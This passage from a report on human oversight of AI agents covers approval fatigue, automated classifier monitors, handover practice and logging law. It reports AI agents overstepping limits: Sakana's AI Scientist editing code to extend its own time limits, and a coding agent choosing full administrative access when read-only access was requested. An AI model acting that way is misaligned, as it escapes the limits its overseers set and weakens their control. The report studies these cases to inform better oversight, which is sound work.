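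Reviewers did not treat AI-authored code more leniently either. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9 percent more comments, and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review. Review declined because of the overall volume of changes and because the company decided, late in the period, to send many of them through automated review and approval. The decline is therefore better evidence of a shortage of reviewers than of carelessness among them.

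This company had enthusiastic management and no limit on spending for AI tools, so the change may be smaller elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a share that has hardly changed since early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests a small number of very productive people accounted for it.

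Among contributors with the strongest signs of automation, labeled "fleet operators" in the analysis, the review rate fell below 30 percent. But their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI-written pull requests. Part of the difference must therefore come from who these people are and what they work on, rather than from their agents.

### Approval prompts

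Reviewers of pull requests see finished work. With approval prompts, people decide while the agent is working whether to allow a single action, such as deleting a folder or installing a program. People who see too many prompts may stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. Most of the commands in the permission prompts are probably harmless and correct to approve, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users may well read plans more carefully, but they also reject plans because they would prefer a different one, which is seldom a reason to reject a routine command such as listing the files in a folder.

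Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Operators at the Australian gas plant had similarly learned to ignore alarms.

To test whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

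The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones, which could produce the same pattern. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. They may have assumed that every prompt was harmless, or they may not have understood the command, and breaks would not solve either problem.

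The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people at work may do better. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative, so it had reason to welcome a low figure. Even so, the experiment is much stronger evidence than the 97 percent figure, because the correct answer was known in every case.

People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. An earlier study by Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that this share exceeded 40 percent among users with about 750 sessions. It also reports that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as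 users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted when something seemed unusual.

These users had moved from approving each step to intervening when they saw a reason to, which is what Sheridan calls supervisory control. This may be a better use of their attention. But experienced users also give agents harder tasks, which could explain the interruptions. The figures also do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed.

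### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that inattention is only part of the problem, because current agents also weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. As they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe. The agent produces more than they can follow, so they fall back on quick judgements. Over time they practise the underlying work less, understand it less well, and become less able to catch errors.

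Companies use people's reactions to train their models. If a tired user approves a plan because its summary is short and confident, training may reward short, confident summaries. The next version's plans would then be easier to approve without thinking, and the cycle would repeat.

The evidence for these steps is uneven.

| Step in the argument | Evidence from AI agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
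|---|---|---|
| People pay less attention to approvals as prompts accumulate | Anthropic's experiment with paid testers | Vigilance and complacency experiments |
| Agents produce more than people can review | The company data of He and colleagues, interviews with developers | Operators facing alarm floods |
| Supervising agents erodes skill | Users' own reports | Pilots, doctors, people writing essays with AI |
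| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | None | Studies of chatbots that agree too readily with users |

The first two steps have reasonable support. The evidence for the third comes mainly from older automation and other uses of AI. Mitchell and colleagues cited an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people while they wrote essays with a language model, but it does not show that they later became worse at finding mistakes. The Polish colonoscopy study is more relevant because it measured doctors' performance without AI, but other changes at the hospitals could explain its result. Nobody has yet followed agent supervisors for a year and tested whether they catch fewer errors than before.

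Mitchell and colleagues described the training loop as something that could happen. It is plausible because people tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them, so training on their preferences can reward agreement. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing agents trained on hurried approvals with agents trained on careful ones.

"Oversight degrades the overseer" also combines a temporary effect with a lasting one. Someone who has read 60 prompts may be inattentive until they take a break, just as Mackworth's observers recovered after a half-hour break. But rest will not restore the skill a programmer may have lost after a year without writing code. The evidence on people supervising agents mostly concerns the temporary effect, while the argument's more alarming conclusions depend on the lasting one.

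Mitchell and colleagues considered the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They replied that a search engine user only evaluates a document, whereas an agent user authorises actions and has to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They also thought that agents were changing too fast for people to catch up. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which suggests that people do adapt somewhat, but it doesn't show whether they adapt enough.

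Their proposed remedies include:

- asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation;
- grouping related actions so that a person can review them together;
- planting known errors to find out whether reviewers notice them;
- limiting the length of sessions and rotating people between tasks;
- having people do some of the work regularly without AI;
- rewarding careful review instead of the volume of output.

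Some of these measures would add to reviewers' workload if companies applied them everywhere. Nobody could write down a view before answering each of a hundred approval prompts, but a manager might do so before one major decision. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. Timing reviewers to see whether they rush is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged, and reviewers who know they are being timed can wait before they click.

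### The case for automated checks

If people miss most dangerous commands, it may be better not to ask them to approve every command. Mitchell and colleagues recommended automated checks for anything that requires no judgement. Those who want a larger role for such checks would have a program examine every action and leave people only the few decisions that need their judgement.

In Anthropic's auto mode, a program called a classifier checks each action before the agent takes it, and either allows or blocks it. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approvals. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans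 starting in August 2026.

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 percent, and did no worse in long sessions. The testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused only 6 that it allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share blocked by just over half a percentage point, but testers would have had to answer a prompt at every step.

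Because auto mode lets agents work longer without interruption, they may also attempt dangerous actions more often. But the testers let through 910 dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier let through 116. At those rates, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode before it let through more than the testers did.

The company also described a case from its own offices. A user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch, which a person glancing at a long command could easily miss. A program can compare the role with the request every time.

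Anthropic's figures from real use are less convincing. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison excluded unflagged sessions.

Fewer prompts might also make people more attentive to those that remain. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous. Someone who sees them all has little reason to suspect any particular one. If a check handles most of them and sends the person 20, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones, one prompt in five should be refused. People would soon learn that the prompts were worth reading.

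That depends on the check not raising so many false alarms that users have a reason to turn it off. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands its classifier blocked in the experiment. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found that about 10 percent of its sessions included a block, but not how many of those blocks were mistaken.

The case is strong for routine commands with a recognisable danger. It is weaker for decisions that depend on what a particular organisation wants, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

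### Judging the checker

An automated check on an agent's actions does not establish that its work is right. In one laboratory, an agent used one fly in place of a group. This was not dangerous, and the result even passed the laboratory's automated check, which compared the final figures with an accepted range. Nobody had set up the check to examine how the agent reached those figures.

An AI reviewer can also examine the agent's method, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent if the two were trained similarly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed 84 percent of pull requests by the end of the period studied, although researchers were only beginning to evaluate how well such reviewers work.

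Someone also has to decide what the check should block and find out what it misses. Users are badly placed to find the misses, because they get no prompt when the check wrongly allows an action. Bainbridge argued that operators cannot monitor a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do. The experiment supports her on individual commands, since people who approve 86 percent of dangerous commands can hardly correct a classifier that allows 11 percent of them.

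But people can judge a check without outperforming it on every command. They can test it with dangerous commands prepared in advance, as Anthropic did, inspect a random sample of the actions it allowed, and see whether the actions it blocked were harmful. A few specialists can do this for thousands of users, with enough time to look up what a command does instead of deciding in two seconds. This is a much better use of human judgement than asking every user to approve every step.

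The specialists should not all work for the seller. Anthropic arranged the comparison between people and its own product, and a company with unusual systems cannot assume that the 89 percent figure applies to it. Deleting a folder, which may be routine at one company, could destroy the only copy of a year's records at another. Passi and Singh recommended that organisations insist on access to logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt an agent. They also wanted reviewers to have the time, expertise and authority to stop the agent. Without these, a reviewer may be blamed for a failure they had no real chance to prevent.

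Even a well-tested check will return some decisions to the user. When auto mode goes back to manual approvals after the check blocks three actions in a row, the user may not have looked at the agent's work for hours. They have to decide whether to approve the next action, but may not know what the agent was trying to do or what it has already changed. This is the out-of-the-loop problem again, and a prompt that shows only the next command will not solve it.

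## What logs, handovers and logging rules have captured

When a user returns to an agent after several hours and approves its next command, the log might record the command, the time and the word "approved". Someone who reads that entry later can tell what the user did, but not whether the user knew what the agent had been doing. Air accident investigators faced the same problem long before AI agents existed.

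### Flight recorders

Airliners have carried flight recorders since the 1960s. One stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the positions of the controls, and another stores cockpit sound. An investigator can compare the two to follow, second by second, what the aircraft did and what the crew said.

Recorders are much weaker evidence of what the crew noticed. On the Eastern Airlines flight that descended into the ground near Miami, the voice recorder picked up the chime of the altitude alert, and nobody in the cockpit mentioned it. The recording proves that the alert sounded, but not whether the pilots missed it or heard it and took it for something unimportant.

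Flight recorders do not always preserve what a pilot could see. The recorders from Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, held the airspeed displayed on the captain's side and on a standby instrument, but not the airspeed displayed on the right, in front of the pilot who was flying. The sensors had been giving false readings, so the displays could have differed. The French investigators recommended that airliners also carry a camera that films the whole instrument panel. A camera would show what the instruments displayed, but not which of them the pilot read.

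A recorder also has to keep its contents long enough. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland. The crew landed safely, but the voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off before it recorded over the emergency.

Investigators can ask a surviving crew what they were thinking. The answers help a great deal, but by then the crew know how the flight ended and may remember a vague worry as a clear warning. Statements made before the outcome was known are better evidence, and people routinely make them when they hand over their work.

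### Shift changes in mission control

For *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (2001), Patterson and Woods observed 16 handovers at NASA's Johnson Space Center during STS-76, the shuttle mission with the hydraulic leak described earlier. The leak stopped after the hydraulic system was off in orbit, according to NASA's *STS-76 Mission Summary*, and managers went ahead with plans for a full-length flight.

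Ohio State University's *Uniting Computers, People at Mission Control* (1998) describes how mission controllers handed over between shifts. They checked on the mission now and then while off duty and read the logs when they arrived. Shifts overlapped by an hour, but they questioned the person they were replacing for only about five minutes. They asked broad questions, such as what was happening with a particular process. Much of the talk was about things a list of readings would not contain, such as an event that nobody could yet explain. A computer could report the current cabin pressure, but not that it had been fluctuating oddly.

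The newcomers also checked their colleagues' thinking. Of the 75 questions the researchers recorded, 8 served to detect errors, for example "Do you know that for sure?" In most of the others, the newcomers asked for more detail, opened a new topic or confirmed what they had understood. *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) reports these figures and compares mission control with Canadian nuclear plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto.

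Mission control was the only one of the four where the outgoing person wrote a one-paragraph summary of the shift before the handover. It was also the only one where the outgoing team routinely passed on its views on possible changes of plan. One outgoing controller thought the leaking power unit should be off during the return to Earth, but the decision at that point was to leave it on. His replacement learned both the decision and the objection, so he could argue the case if the question came up again.

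A log with only the decision would omit that objection. If the unit had then failed during the return, a reviewer who read "unit to remain on for entry" might have concluded that nobody had seen the danger, when a specialist had seen it and others had overruled him. Failing to see a danger requires a different remedy from overruling someone who saw it.

Mission control also prepared people who might be called in. Two on-call controllers, each covering half of the day, had to receive a 15-minute update every day. If one of them took over, a reviewer could find out what he had known beforehand. A manager whom an AI agent calls at random has usually had no such update and may know only what the agent displays.

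Some useful information never reached the official record in these workplaces. Ambulance dispatchers noted crews' meal breaks on a paper form that stayed at the desk for the next dispatcher. They also showed who was in charge by plugging in a headset, and one said it was "almost insulting" to do this before the other person had handed over. A computer record can easily fail to show who is in charge if two people share a login or a decision waits in a queue that both can open.

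Patterson and colleagues looked for 21 handover strategies and found 19 in at least one of four settings. Nobody in any setting repeated information back to check it or went through the topics in the same order every time. The researchers were reanalysing notes they had taken for other purposes, so they may have missed some strategies. They also did not compare good handovers with bad ones, so the study shows what experienced people do, including at NASA, which had a reputation for good handovers, but not which strategies prevent accidents.

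### A trial of handovers in hospitals

The two strategies that were missing from those workplaces became part of a hospital programme called I-PASS. Hospitals had reason to improve their handovers. In 1995, surgeons in Tampa amputated the wrong leg of a patient named Willie King. A clerk had entered the wrong leg in the schedule, and one nurse's handover to another did not mention the error.

I-PASS gives doctors a fixed order for handing over each patient. The examples below are invented.

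| Part of the handover | Example for a child with asthma | What a later reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Stable, but could get worse tonight | How worried the outgoing doctor was |
| Patient summary | Admitted yesterday; breathing improved after treatment | What the doctor believed had happened |
| Action list | Check the oxygen level at midnight | What the doctor asked the next one to do |
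| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If the oxygen level falls, call intensive care | What the doctor expected might go wrong |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions | What the incoming doctor understood |

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested the handover programme with doctors in training at nine children's units in the United States and Canada. The researchers measured errors at each hospital for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then measured again for six months at the same time of year as the first measurement. Hospitals started in three waves. Nurses looked for errors in records, orders and staff reports. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the programme.

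| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that better care could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent. The small change in unpreventable harm could easily be due to chance, as expected if the programme worked by preventing mistakes. Handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before the programme.

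The trial had no control group, so other changes over the same period may have contributed to the fall in errors. The nurses who searched for errors knew which period they were in. Errors fell significantly at six hospitals and did not change significantly at three, two of which had slightly higher error rates afterwards. Two hospitals with very high rates at the start account for much of the average. Without them, the rate fell from 17.3 to 15.1 errors per 100 admissions, or by 13 percent, which is still a worthwhile improvement for a cheap programme.

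It is also unclear which part of the programme helped. The hospitals introduced the format together with a two-hour workshop, role-playing, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign with posters, and the researchers said they could not separate the effects. A company that copied the five headings onto a form but left out the training could not count on the same result.

Later studies suggest that staff don't keep following the format without further effort. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (Tufts, Damron and Flesher, 2020) describes an attempt to restore high compliance at a children's department in West Virginia by adding a new handover tool and then retraining the doctors. The share of handovers with an action list rose from 42 to 91 percent between the two stages. But only 13 percent included illness severity at either stage, and the share with a synthesis by the receiver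 rose only from 25 to 37 percent.

Surgeons were more successful at keeping up the written part of the handover. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers and found that eight of nine elements were still better after 18 months. They found no significant difference in readmissions or in several complications. Readmissions and complications have many causes besides handovers, so this is weak evidence against the programme, but it suggests that a fuller record does not guarantee better care.

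The receiver's synthesis is the only one of the five parts that shows what the incoming doctor understood. In the 2014 trial, receivers gave it aloud, and the researchers checked for it in audio recordings. The written documents they checked had room for the outgoing doctor's assessment, the plans, the medicines and the test results, but nothing from the incoming doctor. A reviewer with only the documents could establish what the incoming doctor had been told, but would have to guess what that doctor had understood.

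Klein and colleagues doubted that repeating information back would prevent many misunderstandings. A question from the person taking over often reveals more about what they have understood. If an incoming doctor asks what to do when a child refuses the oxygen mask, she has probably thought about what could happen overnight.

### Reasons that doctors type into a box

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when an order may be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning. Many systems ask for a reason for the override, which seems an obvious way to record the doctor's thinking.

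*Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues, 2007) covers a year of override reasons from six US veterans' medical centres. Doctors had to enter a reason before overriding a warning about the most serious interactions, but 53 percent of the responses to these warnings were categorised as "no reason provided", presumably because the software accepted almost anything typed in the box. The researchers rated only 20 percent of the reasons as useful to the pharmacist checking the order. Common answers were that the patient had already been taking both drugs, or that someone was monitoring the patient.

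A decision can be sound even if the recorded reason for it is poor. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014), doctors overrode just over half of the warnings, and reviewers considered just over half of those overrides appropriate. If the recorded reasons resemble those at the veterans' centres, a reader could not use them to tell which overrides were appropriate.

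Suppose a doctor overrides a warning about two drugs because the patient has taken them together for six years without trouble, and types "ok" as the reason. The decision may be good, but a reviewer would need the patient's chart to know. Another doctor overrides the same warning for a new patient and types "will monitor". This reason looks better, but its value depends on whether the doctor ordered the blood test. The entry is useful mainly because a reviewer can check that outside the text box.

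Writing compulsory reasons also takes time. At ten seconds per reason, a doctor who gets 60 warnings a day spends ten minutes on them, mostly explaining why unimportant warnings did not matter. People in that position will look for the shortest text the software accepts. Bainbridge had the same objection to hourly logs, which operators can fill in without noticing what they write.

The box also usually opens after the doctor has decided, so the doctor may enter a justification that would satisfy a reader rather than the actual reason for the decision. Neither study could distinguish the two. A compulsory box may still do some good by making the doctor stop and think, but neither study tested this. The studies are good evidence that a rule requiring a reason will produce text, and fairly good evidence that most of that text will be of little use to anyone who reads it.

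Requiring a reason for every response to an AI agent's approval prompt would probably not help, because users who already approve nearly every permission prompt would soon paste in the same word each time.

### Records of the whole process

Even a good record of one override leaves out decisions that other people made earlier, such as which warning system to use, where to set its thresholds and how many warnings a doctor should see. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argued that a reviewer needs records of the whole process, including what both the organisation and the software did. They called a process reviewable if it produces such records at every stage.

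Cobbe and colleagues took the idea from English administrative law, under which judges review decisions by public bodies. The judges ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had the facts right, avoided even the appearance of bias, and did not leave the decision entirely to someone else. They mostly do not ask whether the decision was right. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. Courts have reviewed human decisions this way for decades without being able to observe an official's thinking, and Cobbe and colleagues thought that reviewers could treat software similarly.

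Suppose a council uses software to recommend who gets a housing subsidy. A court can check whether the council considered irrelevant facts without understanding how the model weighs its inputs. It can look at which facts the designers chose to include, which data they trained the model on, what an official entered for a particular applicant, and what the official saw before deciding.

| Stage | Steps | What the council might record |
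|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Why it wanted the software, what it expected to go wrong, what the supplier promised |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Where the data came from, what stood in for facts it could not measure, how the tests defined success |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff training, what the official entered and saw, who decided, what happened to the applicant |
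| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What auditors found, what the council changed, what it released and to whom |

The first stage matters because it can determine whether a decision can be explained later. In one Australian case that Cobbe and colleagues cited, an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the outside company that owned the system claimed intellectual property rights in it. No record made on the day of the decision could have helped, because the agency would have had to demand access in the contract years before.

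Records should also state how developers chose to measure success, because that choice can determine what counts as a fair decision. Critics of a program that predicted reoffending in the United States pointed out that, among people who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white defendants. Its developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both statements were true, but a program in that situation cannot satisfy both definitions of fairness. Reviewers can debate the choice only if someone recorded which definition the developers used.

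Cobbe and colleagues insisted that records of the decision itself show what actually happens, since practice tends to drift from the written procedure. An AI agent can also depart from its instructions. Passi and Singh describe how Sakana AI, a software company, set time limits on experiments run by its AI Scientist, an agent that automates research. When experiments ran over the limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend it. A record of only the starting settings would show the original limit but not the agent's attempt to change it.

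Cobbe and colleagues advised against storing everything to capture what happens. The records can take up enormous storage, and those about applicants for benefits or asylum can harm the applicants if they leak or the police take an interest. Too much information can also hide what matters, deliberately or not. If a council answers a complaint with 40,000 lines of log entries, for example, it hasn't explained what happened. But an incomplete record can also mislead, by suggesting that the fault lies in the one part that someone recorded.

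They proposed four tests for what to keep. The information should be relevant to the person who will demand an account, accurate and complete, proportionate to how much that person needs to know, and understandable to them. An engineer looking for a fault and a court assigning liability would therefore get different records of the same decision.

These tests are sensible but hard to apply beforehand, because an organisation seldom knows who will ask. A detail that seems irrelevant when an official approves a subsidy may become the main question a year later. Cobbe and colleagues did not try their framework on a real system, so there is no evidence on what it costs or whether reviewers with such records reach better judgements. They also left each organisation to decide what to record about the software's user. In administrative law, a judge who wants to know whether an official merely accepted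 someone else's recommendation can look at letters, file notes and witness statements, but an official who clicks "accept" on a screen may leave none of these.

### The EU's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes logging a legal requirement for high-risk systems. These are systems that are part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or that their makers intend for one of eight listed areas, which include hiring, education and the administration of justice. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

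| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs it controls for a suitable period, at least six months |
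| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it; monitor the system; keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six months.

For most systems, Article 12 states what the logs are for but does not list the events to record. The purposes are to help identify risks and major modifications, let the provider follow how the system performs after sale, and let the deployer monitor it in use. An engineer could satisfy these purposes by logging inputs, outputs, errors and software versions.

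The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on a camera against a list of wanted people. For these systems, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This is the closest the four articles come to requiring a record of human review, but the log doesn't have to include what the two people compared or whether either of them hesitated.

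Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The experiments on complacency show that these concerns are justified. But the requirements apply to the design of the system and include no duty to record whether a particular overseer was in fact alert.

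Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants, and a recruiter rejects everyone below the top 20. If an applicant complains seven months later, the company may already have lawfully deleted the automatic log. If the log still exists, it may show the applicant's score and the software version, but the four articles do not require the company to record whether the recruiter opened the application. Another provision, Article 86, gives some people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. This gives a careful company a reason to keep more than the minimum, but it does not require a record of the recruiter's review.

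The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The Council of the EU gave the change its final approval on 29 June 2026 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing one on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. A company that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act only if the EU has adopted the standard for this purpose and published a reference to it in its Official Journal. Until then, companies have to interpret "events" for themselves.

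Many AI agents may fall outside these rules. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, because that depends on their intended use. An agent that sorts job applications would probably count as high-risk, but a general coding agent probably would not, even if it could delete a company's billing records.

They also argue that the Act assumes a system with fixed boundaries and clearly divided roles, and that agents fit this badly. Under the retention rule, for example, each company has to keep only the logs under its own control. But one company may run the model, another build the agent, and a third use it with a fourth company's tools. If the agent sends a wrong payment, each may hold a correct log of its own part, and a reviewer may have to obtain and match all of them to find out what the person who approved the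 payment was shown.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in making it. Extra safeguards apply to significant decisions of that kind, including the right to contest the decision and have a person intervene. An organisation therefore has to be able to tell a meaningful review from a token one.

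The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, explained the difference before the 2025 Act in its *Guidance on AI and data protection*. Reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh and interpret it, consider the available information and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The ICO also considers analysing why and how often reviewers accept or reject a system's output a key part of monitoring. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

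This goes further than the EU's logging articles, because an organisation may have to prove the quality of the review. Agreement rates alone will not prove it, since a reviewer may agree with nearly everything out of carelessness or because the system is nearly always right. The organisation would need evidence from the individual reviews, or would have to test reviewers with planted errors.

The guidance advises organisations to keep a record of decisions made by an AI system, including whether anyone asked for a person to intervene or contested the decision, and whether the organisation changed it. These entries cover what the affected person did and the result, so a reviewer who spent an hour on a complaint and one who spent ten seconds could both produce the entry "contested; not changed".

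### What the rules leave out about the reviewer

Companies that sell tools for AI agents have started to give more specific advice. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends logging the agent's action, who reviewed it, when they were notified and when they responded, what they decided and why, and whether the request was passed to someone else. It also recommends that, before sending the request, the system store the context of the decision, including the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the data behind it and the possible consequences.

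This would provide several details that a flight recorder or an Article 12 log might lack. The times of the request and the approval set an upper limit on how long the reviewer could have spent. If a request went out at 14:02:10 and the approval came back at 14:02:14, the reviewer could not have read a ten-page explanation in between. A long interval proves much less, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

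The stored context has a similar weakness. AWS advises against sending reviewers raw logs. It suggests giving them a document that highlights the main factors, which they can open through the approval system or a temporary link. A later investigator could read everything available and might assume that the reviewer had read it too. To prevent that mistake, the system would have to log whether the reviewer opened the document and what the approval screen displayed. AWS's list of items to log includes neither. The guidance is a seller's advice and has no legal force.

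The EU articles and the ICO's guidance set no specific requirement to record any of the following about an ordinary review:

- which information the reviewer actually opened;
- what the reviewer thought the situation was before seeing the system's recommendation;
- which alternatives the reviewer considered;
- what the reviewer was unsure of, or asked about;
- how many other cases were waiting at the time.

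Lawmakers had some reason to leave these out. Requiring all five for every decision would produce the same filler as the compulsory box in the prescribing software, and closely tracking what employees open and for how long is surveillance. The last item is different because the software already has the length of the queue and can store it without asking anyone. An investigator could also use it to see whether the reviewer had ten minutes or ten seconds for the case.

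## What an escalation record should contain

Suppose an AI agent is cleaning up a company's customer database. It finds 412 pairs of records with the same name and address, assumes they are duplicates, and asks to delete the older record in each pair. A manager approves. Three weeks later, a customer who shares a name and address with his father complains that his account is missing. Nine of the pairs turn out to belong to two different people, and the only trace of the decision is the log entry "approved, 14:02".

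The company wants to know whether the manager made a bad decision or a reasonable one that turned out badly. A full escalation record might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| System and permissions | Version 3.2 of the data agent, which can read, edit and delete customer records | Software |
| Trigger | Company rule that deleting more than 100 customer records needs approval | Software |
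| Goal and steps so far | Remove duplicates before the mailing; matched names and addresses, then compared phone numbers | Agent, with the database's own log attached |
| What is irreversible | Nothing for 30 days, then the backup expires | Software |
| Deadline and default | 17:00; without an answer, the agent deletes nothing and some households get two letters | Software |
| Options | Delete, merge, leave the older records out of the mailing, or check further | Agent |
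| Recommendation and uncertainty | Delete; phone numbers match in 371 pairs and differ in 41 | Agent |
| Shown and opened | Summary with five sample pairs, all with matching phone numbers, open for 55 seconds; the 41 mismatches appeared only in the full list, which the manager did not open | Software |
| Cases waiting | 23 | Software |
| Times | Request sent 13:20, opened 14:01, approved 14:02 | Software |
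| Decision | Approved by the customer data manager, who can approve up to 1,000 deletions; "Same name and address, and we have the backup" | Software, except for the reason |
| People told | The marketing team | Software |
| Action and outcome | Agent deleted 412 records at 14:03; nine pairs were two people each; staff restored those records after 21 days | Software, with the outcome added by staff |

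A reviewer can settle much more from this than from the log entry.

| Question | "Approved, 14:02" | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone approve the deletion? | Yes | Yes |
| Did that person have the authority? | Unknown | Yes |
| Was there reason to doubt some of the pairs? | Unknown | Yes, the 41 mismatches |
| Did the manager see that reason? | Unknown | Almost certainly not |
| Was there time to check? | Unknown | Nearly three hours, but 23 other requests were waiting |
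| Was there a safer way to meet the deadline? | Unknown | Yes, leaving the older records out of the mailing |
| Did the manager consider that relatives can share a name? | Unknown | Still unknown |

A reviewer with the full record might fairly conclude that the manager should have opened the list, since she didn't have to decide in under a minute. But the summary left out the most important fact, so a reprimand alone would leave the next manager with the same misleading screen.

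Direct evidence supports including some of these fields, because researchers or investigators have seen people make mistakes, or a review fail, when the information was missing. The case for including the others is an inference.

### The agent and its request

An escalation record should include the system's version and permissions, because both may have changed by the time anyone investigates. If the company repeats the task a month later with a newer model, the result is weak evidence of what the old one did. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), a design for recording how people correct AI-generated descriptions of data, would therefore require the model and prompt versions to be recorded with every human intervention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing both the permissions an agent requested and those it received. In its example, one agent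 asks that another be given a refund tool and the right to pay out up to 5,000. A permission check refuses both because the first agent has no payment rights to pass on. A log of only the granted permissions would omit the attempt. Both recommendations come from reasoning about design, so the support for recording this information is inference.

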